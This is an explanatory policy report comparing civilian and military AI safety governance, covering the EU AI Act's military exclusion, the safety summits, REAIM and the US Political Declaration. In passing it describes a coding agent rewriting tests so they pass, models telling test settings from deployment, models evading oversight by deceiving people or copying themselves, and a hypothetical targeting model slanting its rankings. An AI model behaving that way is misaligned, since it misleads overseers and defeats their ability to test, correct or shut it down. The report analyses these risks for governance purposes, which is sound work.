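# Why military and civilian AI safety governance developed separately, and what falls between them

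## What the civilian and military tracks are and how each began

Governments handle AI safety through two largely separate tracks. The civilian track consists of the laws, summits, state institutes and company commitments that cover advanced AI models outside military use. The military track consists of the declarations, directives, weapons rules and arms-control talks that cover AI used by armed forces. Many civilian texts contain a military exclusion, a clause that exempts defence or national security uses.

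The same commercial models now have both civilian and military uses. Google, Meta and OpenAI once barred military use of their models but have since dropped the bans. In *Piercing the Veil*, an essay on international law and armed conflict, Viveros Álvarez (2026) describes most current efforts as "siloed" and argues that the technology, recent wars and the companies' own conduct have already erased the boundary in practice. Governance remains divided, though. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November 2026 report from a China-led body with a Cambridge academic among its co-leads, acknowledges military applications as an important part of AI safety governance but leaves them out, "in keeping with its research focus".

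### The terms

A general-purpose model can do many tasks and can go into many products, civilian or military. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can draft a letter, repair a program and summarise an intelligence report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned at the first AI safety summit, contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) set up Project Maven in 2017. The project began as narrow AI. It used neural networks to recognise and classify targets in battlefield data, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group.

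A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4o was one in January 2025 but no longer is. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the scope note for the first such summit, defines the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so the models that qualify change as the technology advances.

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developer and user did not intend. For example, a coding agent is misaligned if it is told to make a program pass its tests and quietly rewrites the tests instead. An agent that tries to fix the program and fails has made a simple error, and one that gives a criminal the malware he asks for is being misused. Ordinary performance testing finds errors fairly well but is worse at finding misalignment, partly because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly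 distinguish test settings from real deployment.

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. One example is a munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar matching a stored signature. *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, Boulanin's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes similar wording as the most common working definition, but states have not agreed on it. When the chair of the Geneva talks proposed such wording in 2023, China objected that it was not clear enough, and Russia objected that the group had not discussed it enough. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) also points out that some military AI is not an autonomous weapon and that some autonomous weapons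 may contain no AI.

A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or assessments, which a person then approves or rejects. Israel's Gospel, for example, processes satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to support targeting. Such a system differs from an autonomous weapon because a person makes the decision, but that person may contribute little. Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, describes Israel's use of AI targeting systems in Gaza as involving little human oversight.

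### Two histories

| Year | Military track | Civilian track |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The Pentagon issues its first directive on autonomy in weapons | |
| 2014–2016 | States hold yearly expert meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva, then set up a formal group | |
| 2019–2021 | The Geneva group's 11 guiding principles; AI principles from the Pentagon and NATO | General AI principles from the OECD and the G20 |
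| 2023 | Revised Pentagon directive; first REAIM summit; US Political Declaration; UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Company commitments to the White House; first company safety framework; Bletchley summit; UK AI Safety Institute |
| 2024 | Second REAIM summit; UN resolution on military AI in general | Seoul summit; EU AI Act |
| 2025–2026 | The Geneva group continues work on a draft text | Paris and India summits; more company safety frameworks; a California law on frontier developers |

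The military track is about a decade older and began with weapons. After the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2012, the main venue was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers and whose members decide by consensus. The expert group they set up in late 2016 agreed on principles in 2019 and then made slow progress. At the 2023 sessions, Boulanin found delegates repeating the same disputes over whether to aim for a binding instrument or voluntary measures, whether they needed a definition first, and whether human control should be the central idea. Meanwhile, armed forces and alliances wrote their own principles. The Pentagon's five, from 2020, were responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability and governability.

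For most of that period, diplomats discussed AI and international security almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons. The discussion widened to other military applications, including logistics and command, only in 2023, through the REAIM summit (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) and the Political Declaration, a non-binding US text on responsible military use.

The civilian track began with general principles for AI, but its work on frontier models dates from 2023 and has different origins. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, and by July the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from leading companies. In September Anthropic published the first safety framework, a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities and behaviours it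 tests for and what it does about them. In November Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and set up an institute to test models, and other governments set up their own.

Law has lagged behind company practice. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed a transparency law for frontier developers in 2025. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, but they described most risk management as voluntary and said a few jurisdictions were starting to require parts of it by law.

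The two tracks took their modern form within months of each other, but in different parts of government. Britain's science and technology ministry handled the Bletchley summit, while the Dutch foreign and defence ministries issued the call to action from the first REAIM summit. The two subjects met once, in July 2023, when the UN Security Council held its first formal session on AI and discussed both the misuse of chatbots and AI in nuclear command. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the council that generative AI was largely dual use (usable for both civilian and military ends) and that people could misuse it to develop weapons. Russia questioned whether the council should be discussing these subjects and said the Geneva convention was the proper forum for military AI.

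Defence officials did not push to join the civilian debate either. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes a defence community that kept to its own internal standards and tacitly assumed that exclusions in civilian rules would shield it from the rules' effects.

### Models on one side, uses on the other

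The tracks differ in what they regulate, which probably matters more than their difference in venue. The civilian track examines what a model can do and how it tends to behave before it is released, regardless of who its customers will be. The military track examines a use, a weapon or a commander's decision.

In a company safety framework, which is an example of the civilian method, the developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The developer tests each new model and, if the model crosses the threshold, adds the safeguards it has promised or holds back the release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Governments took on part of this work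 at Bletchley. In the UK government's statement on safety testing, they recognised a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries.

The model has too many uses for anyone to list beforehand, so evaluators look at its capabilities instead. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of the assessment, the same system may give medical advice, check code for vulnerabilities and generate photos.

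The UK government named two priorities for the Bletchley summit: loss of control over advanced systems, and misuse, particularly by non-state actors. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank observed that even the discussion of cyberattacks seemed to stop at non-state actors, although policymakers in Washington worried a good deal about China. The agenda included misalignment but largely left out states' armed forces, both as users of the models and as a possible source of harm.

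The military track starts from international humanitarian law, which governs what people do in armed conflict. An attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and must take precautions. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, treats AI as a tool whose legal position depends on how people use it. Rosen notes that, as a result, a decision-support system would not necessarily go through a weapons review, because it is not itself a weapon.

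Armed forces test their systems, and the Political Declaration, as Afina and Persi Paoli describe it, calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. But these tests usually measure how well a system performs in a stated use. Under the Pentagon's reliability principle, for example, officials are supposed to set out an AI capability's potential uses, then test and monitor it across them. This approach suits an image classifier for drone footage, but it suits a general-purpose model less well because the model has no stated use until someone gives it one.

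At the 2023 Geneva sessions, some states held firmly to existing law on the use of weapons. The chair's draft asked states to ensure that a weapon system was sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable, which are properties of the technology as well as of its use. The United States and Britain had adopted similar principles at home but opposed them in the international text, arguing that humanitarian law does not contain them. The rule that survived prohibits using weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, a formulation that Boulanin calls "rather tautological".

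Suppose a company licenses a language model to a military headquarters, where staff use it to rank possible targets. Months earlier, a civilian evaluator may have checked whether the model helps novices with pathogens and whether it deceives its testers. A military reviewer would check whether the ranking is accurate enough for this kind of target, and whether the officer relying on it can still meet an attacker's legal duties. If the model tends to slant its answers in some unusual circumstances, both could do their jobs properly and still miss it, because the evaluator never tried the model on targeting, while the reviewer measured accuracy in the expected circumstances and wasn't looking for such tendencies.

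The contrast is one of emphasis and has many exceptions. The EU's AI Act regulates many systems according to the risk of their use, and the Atlantic Council describes US civilian regulation as focused mainly on use cases, with additional guidance for powerful models. On the military side, a US national security memorandum of October 2024 dealt almost exclusively with frontier models, although most of the accompanying restrictions were lists of prohibited and high-impact uses.

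### Four candidate explanations

Several causes could have produced this split, and more than one may be at work. Each would have somewhat different effects, so each can be tested against particular laws, forums and deployments.

The simplest explanation for the separation is legal competence over defence. Csernatoni notes that security and defence are not EU competences, and that the AI Act's military exclusion was justified by the member states' sovereign right to ensure their own national security. If this is the main cause, a legislature that does have power over its armed forces should have much less reason to exclude them.

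The politics of who joins which forum could also keep military AI off civilian agendas. Some ten weeks before the Bletchley summit, the British MP Darren Jones wrote in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023) that if China came, "the military aspect will be off the agenda". On this account, organisers narrow the agenda to gain attendance, so exclusions should be most common in forums that rivals attend together.

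An exclusion of military AI based on secrecy and command authority would be harder to negotiate away. Civilian evaluation often requires outsiders to see a model and its test results, but states, as Rosen puts it, are unwilling to be transparent about sensitive military and intelligence tools. Commanders also answer to a chain of command that does not include a civilian regulator. Such an exclusion should persist even among allies, and even where the lawmaker has full power over defence.

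Finally, the people who separated civilian from military AI governance may have assumed that military AI was narrow and purpose-built. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 mentions lethal autonomous weapons as an application of narrow AI and leaves such topics to "other fora". But *Mind the Gap* (2024) had already described the repurposing of commercial general-purpose models for military use. If this assumption is why civilian governance excludes military AI, the exclusions should start to loosen as such repurposing becomes widely known.

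## European law and its military exclusions

The EU's AI Act is a fairly direct test of the first explanation, legal competence. The Act is mainly a product-safety law for the European single market. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers developers of general-purpose models.

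### The wording

Article 2(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes AI systems from the law to the extent that they are sold, put into service or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national ...". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved. Recital 24, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble, guides how to read the exclusion.

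The exclusion applies only to systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer who offers one system for both military and civilian purposes must make it comply with the Act. The Act does not, however, cover an army's use of that system for military purposes. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, give the example of a company that offers a system for identifying people at a distance, for both law enforcement and national security. The company must comply, but an intelligence agency that uses such a system to gather intelligence is outside the law. A summary on the European Commission's website misleadingly describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes, although the article bases the exclusion on sale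 and use and does not mention design.

The phrase "with or without modification" means that the exclusion also covers products not built for military use. A headquarters could use an off-the-shelf chatbot to draft operational plans, or have a contractor retrain it on classified documents first, and the use would fall outside the Act either way.

The AI Act's military exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it depends on the activity rather than on who carries it out. A private contractor running a targeting system for a defence ministry gets the same exclusion as the ministry would, but the ministry is not exempt simply because it is a defence ministry. The Act still covers police work, even when it concerns threats to public security, though public security is hard to separate from national security in practice. Vogiatzoglou points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National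 Security Exception* (2024) that EU law defines the two in very similar terms. The Court of Justice separates them mainly by how serious and specific a threat is, which a developer can hardly know when putting a system on the market.

The Act applies if anyone later uses an excluded system for another purpose, even temporarily. Recital 24 mentions civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement and public security purposes. For example, the Act would apply if an army lent its drone-image software to a flood rescue service. Whoever puts the system to the new use must make it comply, and the Commission expects them to check compliance beforehand. The original developer may not have kept records suited to such a check.

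### How the exclusion came about

The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Slovenia, which chaired the Council of member states in the second half of that year, then circulated a compromise text with a justification for the exemption. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected that the justification left unclear whether the Act would cover a company that developed a military system on its own initiative, without a government contract, and whether the exemption would include military activities without lethal force, such as peacekeeping.

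The military exclusion in the final text of the EU AI Act covers private developers through its wording on entities, and Recital 24 extends the reasoning behind it from lethal force to "other AI systems in the context of military and defence activities". Peacekeeping remains a little uncertain because the same recital treats humanitarian purposes as civilian.

The national security exclusion was more contentious. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. Smuha's commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, lists the Act's scope among the points on which the lawmakers disagreed. Vogiatzoglou dates the present wording to the last stage of the talks and traces it to 2021, when member states tried to extend the exception to private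 actors in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. The year before, in a case brought by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, the Court of Justice had held that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves, and that EU law applies where a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches. The AI Act uses nearly the same words as the 2021 text, and Vogiatzoglou argues that they conflict with the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act.

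### What the treaty explains

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security solely to each member state. The AI Act rests mainly on a different treaty article, which lets the EU harmonise rules for the single market. Smuha describes a fear that governments would otherwise adopt diverging national AI rules. A single-market legal basis supports regulating products sold across borders much better than it supports regulating how an army uses them.

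The limits of EU competence explain why there is an exclusion, but they explain its breadth much less well. The Court had already held that a state can't make EU law inapplicable just by invoking national security, and the Act regulates suppliers who sell to both military and civilian customers. Recital 24 also gives reasons unrelated to the division of powers. It describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI and cites the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work. A national parliament with full authority over its armed forces could give the same reasons. The treaty probably made some exclusion unavoidable, and governments then obtained a wider one than it required.

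### Systems and models

Article 2(3) mentions only AI *systems*. The Act distinguishes a system, such as a chatbot or a targeting application, from the general-purpose *model* inside it, and the duties in its general-purpose chapter apply to models. Two neighbouring paragraphs, one exempting scientific research and the other development work before release, cover "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters evidently could have exempted models in Article 2(3) too. On a literal reading, a developer that sells a general-purpose model only to defence ministries must still meet the duties for models.

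Governments can reply that Article 2(3) protects member states' powers over national security in any event, and a demand from Brussels for test results on a classified model could well intrude on those powers. The literal reading seems stronger for a model that is also sold to the public, where the duties apply anyway, than for one built to a ministry's order. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

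The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the amount of computation in training as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

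Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment as one possible source.

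Under the Code's procedure, the developer identifies a risk, estimates its likelihood and severity, decides whether the level is acceptable and, if not, adds mitigations and assesses it again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories are to follow these steps for each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. This is probably as close as European law comes to a rule on misaligned models in military use. But the developer decides what is acceptable, and the Code sets no test for any particular military task.

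A model sold to both civilian and defence buyers stays covered by EU law, at least for its civilian release. The European Commission, in its guidelines on general-purpose models, treats any further development by the developer, before or after release, as part of the same model's life and expects risk assessment to continue throughout. A developer that fine-tunes its public model for a ministry has therefore not made a new model. On paper, the risk assessment should cover the ministry's version too, although the ministry could object on national security grounds.

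A ministry or contractor that fine-tunes a model itself normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach that level, and far less computation is enough to change how a model behaves. A ministry could therefore retrain a model on targeting data and alter its behaviour considerably without triggering a new assessment, even if the military exclusion does not cover models.

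### The timetable

The Act took effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the stage on high-risk systems. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the date for the new bans.

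| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including many used in employment |
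| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The model duties, which are the most likely to still apply after a sale to the military, are already enforceable. The high-risk duties, originally due to take effect in August 2026, are not yet enforceable.

### One model, three sales

Suppose an American company trains a large language model, above the 10²⁵ threshold, and makes three sales in Europe.

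The company first offers the model to the public as a chatbot. This places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, so the company must assess and reduce the risks, even if it is based outside the EU. If it follows the Code, those risks include loss of control.

Next the company fine-tunes a copy and sells it to a European defence ministry, which uses it to rank possible targets. The targeting system is outside the Act, and would be even if the ministry had bought the public version unchanged or a contractor operated the system. Because the company did the fine-tuning itself, the copy is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the company's duty to keep assessing that model arguably still applies to the copy once the ministry has it. But that assessment would concern the model's general risks, and the Act would not require anyone to check how well the copy ranks targets or whether it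 slants the ranking. International humanitarian law would still bind the ministry's use of the results.

Then the ministry uses the same copy to screen job applicants. Screening applicants for accounting jobs is hard to call an exclusively military purpose, so the Act applies to the recruitment system. The ministry could argue that selecting combat troops is a defence purpose, and the text doesn't clearly settle the point. Who must comply depends on what the company supplied the system for. If it was recruitment, the company has duties as the system's developer. If the ministry bought the system only for targeting and then repurposed it, Recital 24 makes the ministry responsible for compliance. The company could probably keep the two uses apart by supplying targeting and recruitment applications as separate systems built on one model.

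From December 2027, the recruitment system will have to meet EU requirements on risk management, testing and human oversight, which will never apply to the targeting system. Until then, few EU AI rules apply to the recruitment system either, although EU law already bans some practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions.

### The case for the exclusion and the worry about civilian life

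Defenders of the exclusion argue that other rules fit military AI better. A conformity assessment written for hiring software or medical devices does little to help decide whether an attack is proportionate, a question humanitarian law at least addresses. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who says that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Gambula also argues that constitutional and sovereignty limits prevent the EU from running central oversight like the Pentagon's.

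Some European law still applies despite the exclusion. Vogiatzoglou notes that data protection law covers many security systems, for instance where they rely on personal data that private companies first collected.

The critics in Besliu's article mostly worry about military systems entering civilian life. A system built only for the military has never gone through the Act's assessment. Its developers may have trained it on classified data, or on data about people who never consented. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that an assessment at the point of civilian use comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what they assumed. Ajanovic also describes a steady demand to adapt security tools for other fields, such as monitoring street activism with surveillance software built to detect terrorists.

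Recital 24 requires such a system to comply with the law on any civilian use, so it cannot legally go unassessed. The critics make a stronger case when they question whether anyone can carry out this requirement. The user responsible for compliance may have no access to the training data, and no EU institution tracks AI systems from the European Defence Fund after a project ends. The fund has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on AI for military settings where data are scarce, and €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. The Commission told Besliu that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that".

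There is little evidence that European systems are moving from military to civilian use in this way. One company in FaRADAI, HENSOLDT, makes mission computers that can link military sensors to civilian aircraft, but it told Besliu that neither had gone into civilian use. In Besliu's most concrete case, commercial technology moved into military use, when an Israeli military intelligence unit used facial recognition from the firm Corsight alongside Google Photos. General-purpose models usually move in that direction too, so the more common problem is probably models that were assessed for civilian release but not for military use.

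### Other exclusions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with a wider membership, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention. Unlike the AI Act's exclusion, it does not require the purpose to be exclusively military, and it has no rule for dual-use products. States need not apply the convention to national security activities, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law.

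Here too, legal competence explains only part of the result. The organisation's founding statute of 1949 already excluded national defence from its work, so the defence clause follows almost automatically, but the statute does not exclude national security. Vogiatzoglou attributes that carve-out to the political will of states and finds it hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights, the organisation's main treaty, does not exclude national security from its scope. Eleven non-member states also negotiated the convention, five of them Latin American and the rest wealthy OECD members, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

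Their mapping covers the EU and other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use the models. The researchers coded individual legal provisions as they stood on 30 July 2026, and also recorded where they had confirmed that no rule existed. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions addressed uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate models.

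If rules attach only to uses, a military exclusion removes every duty, because none applies separately to the model. The EU's model chapter and SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, leave some duties in place. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the Code's safety measures will spread beyond Europe because developers find it costly to customise a model for each market. By the same reasoning, some civilian safeguards would carry over into military sales, but only as long as defence customers get essentially the same model as everyone else.

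## International summits and United Nations mandates

Legal competence only partly explains the European exclusions, and it explains very little of the separation in international diplomacy. Governments that convene a summit choose its agenda, and the UN General Assembly can discuss almost any question of security, development or science. Yet governments set up separate summits, resolutions and expert bodies for civilian and military AI. South Korea hosted a summit of each kind in Seoul in 2024, four months apart.

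### The civilian summits

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models. The declaration covers deliberate misuse and failures to control models or align them with human intent, but it does not mention armed forces.

At the civilian Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries agreed to work out thresholds for severe risk. China attended but did not sign. The ministers' examples included a model that helps non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, which leaves out an army that wants the same help. They also included a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. This second example describes misalignment and applies regardless of who the user is.

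Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed a separate set of commitments in Seoul. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to assess its models against that level, including before deployment. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit.

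These commitments contain no military exclusion, so they formally apply when a company sells its model to a defence ministry. When setting its thresholds, a company may consider where customers will deploy a model, so it could set one for targeting, but it doesn't have to. The closest military counterpart is the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a voluntary guideline that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote for companies. In Seoul, by contrast, companies made specific promises in their own names, with a deadline.

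The later civilian summits paid less attention to safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined, and the British government complained that the statement did not adequately address harder questions of national security. France included military AI on the margins of the summit, where about two dozen states endorsed a separate declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, but the main statement did not cover the subject. In New Delhi a year later, the United States and China both endorsed a text that emphasized "industry-led voluntary measures", as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site that covers US government technology.

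The International AI Safety Report has a similar gap. Its first full edition leaves lethal autonomous weapons to other forums because it classes them as narrow AI. That is a reasonable ground for leaving out a missile seeker but a poor one for leaving out a language model at a military headquarters, since the report is about that kind of AI.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM series for military AI. The table sets its three summits beside the four civilian ones.

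| Summit | Track | Countries endorsing the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Military | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Civilian | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Civilian | 27 | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Military | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Civilian | About 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Military | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |
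| New Delhi, February 2026 | Civilian | More than 80 | Yes | Yes |

The military counts for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. At A Coruña, 85 states attended but only 35 had signed by the close, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report published in Dawn. The latest list of signatories, in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names, including Britain, France and Pakistan. China endorsed neither earlier text according to the Reuters report, but it endorsed the first according to the RSIS commentary, which goes through the summits one by one.

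China and the United States left for different reasons. China rejected the 2024 text mainly over its wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The United States endorsed that text and withdrew its support only after the change of administration in 2025. Just Security connects the withdrawal to a wider rejection of international norm-building that also appears in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy.

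A commentator cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* suggests that both countries declined because military AI involves secret capabilities, so a state that follows a rule cannot easily check whether its rival does too. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why both endorsed the Hague text, when military AI was just as secret. The absence of the US and China may also have put off smaller states. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* argues that governments unsure of their standing with Washington or Beijing hesitate to sign principles that either might oppose.

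The military track also comes closest to the civilian track's concerns in the A Coruña text. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) lists loss of control among the risks of military AI, beside miscalculation, bias and escalation. Under the text, states should recognise the need to consider "unanticipated, emergent behaviours" when they assess risks, and should anticipate advances that outpace their methods of checking systems, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". The signatories support research on interpretability, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs.

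Military and civilian diplomats now know something of each other's concerns, but the REAIM document has less practical content than its vocabulary suggests. It does not define loss of control, which a military reader could take to mean a crisis that gets out of hand. It "invites" states to act, and asks them only to "consider" a risk assessment. For testing, it ties each system to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated", which is the military track's usual approach but suits a general-purpose model badly.

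The signatories also left out much of the expert advice they had. In September 2025, a commission that the Dutch government set up for the REAIM process made five core recommendations. According to RSIS, the text includes two of them but omits a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

### The Political Declaration, measure by measure

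The most detailed text on the military track is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched at the Hague summit. A revised version opened for endorsement in November 2023. The declaration's ten core measures apply to all "military AI capabilities", which Steene and Jenks (2023), in a paper of the same title, take to include decision-support systems, intelligence tools and even payroll software. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the declaration.

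| Measure | What states should do | Applied to a language model that ranks targets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt and implement the principles | Applies as to any system |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, so that use complies with international law; consider using AI to protect civilians better | Covers how officers use the ranking |
| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications | Applies, since targeting is high-consequence |
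| D | Minimise unintended bias | Covers some slanted rankings |
| E | Ensure that the relevant personnel take appropriate care | Applies to developers and users |
| F | Make methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation auditable by their own defence personnel | Hard to meet if the supplier keeps its training data secret |
| G | Train those who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its limits and not to over-trust it | Applies to the officer who approves targets |
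| H | Give each capability explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them | Fits the targeting application better than the model inside it |
| I | Test safety, security and effectiveness within those uses, throughout the system's life; monitor systems that keep learning | Would show whether rankings are accurate in expected conditions |
| J | Put safeguards in place against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour | Covers misalignment, if someone notices it |

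Much of this wording is older than the Declaration. NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Steene and Jenks trace measure D to the Pentagon's 2020 principles and note that it resembles NATO's. Measures H, I and J also closely follow NATO's wording on reliability and governability, which calls for well-defined uses, testing within those uses, and the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Officials wrote both sets of principles before ChatGPT existed, mostly with purpose-built systems in mind. This supports the fourth explanation, the assumption that military AI was narrow.

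Measure H calls for military AI to have well-defined uses. Steene and Jenks warn that the less well defined a system's use is, the more likely it is to produce unintended outcomes. An army that adopts a general-purpose model can satisfy the measure by defining only the application's use, such as "rank these sites for an analyst to review". It would then test the application under measure I, but those tests could miss tendencies the model already had.

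Steene and Jenks stress that Measure F calls only for a state's own defence personnel to be able to audit a system. The Declaration therefore gives evaluators from civilian institutes no role, even in a country that runs such an institute and endorsed the text. Because the endorsing states include many close US allies, the restriction fits the third explanation, secrecy and command authority, rather better than it fits rivalry.

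#### Deactivating a system that misbehaves

Measure J is the clause most directly relevant to misalignment. Its phrase "unintended behavior" describes what a misaligned model does well enough, whatever the cause. Steene and Jenks read the measure as applying to every military AI capability, weapon or not, in both design and operations. They also expect stricter safeguards where the possible consequences are worse.

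Their example is a space-launch vehicle that monitors itself and self-destructs if something goes wrong. This works because engineers know the intended flight path and can easily measure a departure from it. A list of targets has no equivalent path, so while an analyst can spot a ranking that puts a hospital at the top, a model that consistently overrates one kind of evidence could produce plausible lists for months. And once an officer has approved a recommendation and the strike has happened, deactivating the model does not undo it. For measure J to work on a misaligned model, an army would need tests or monitoring designed to detect misalignment, which the Declaration neither describes nor rules out.

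The first version of the Declaration was stronger here. The February 2023 text, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, said states should design and engineer their systems to include the ability to disengage or deactivate them. The final version gives that ability as an example of an appropriate safeguard. The drafters also removed a sentence saying that safeguards could come from those designed for "AI capabilities not intended for military use". That sentence would have explicitly invited military officials to borrow from civilian AI safety, though its removal doesn't stop them from doing so.

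#### What endorsement binds a state to do

Steene and Jenks say that the Declaration neither adds to nor alters states' obligations under international law. Its measures use "should", but a closing list of six commitments uses "will". Endorsing states commit to implementing the measures, publicising their commitment and releasing "appropriate information" about implementation. They also commit to supporting other efforts at responsible use, continuing to talk to one another, refining or adding measures, and promoting the text to other countries.

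A state that endorsed the Declaration and then fielded a system with no off switch would break a political promise and face embarrassment at most. The text sets no deadline or reporting format and requires no inspections, and each state decides which information is appropriate to release.

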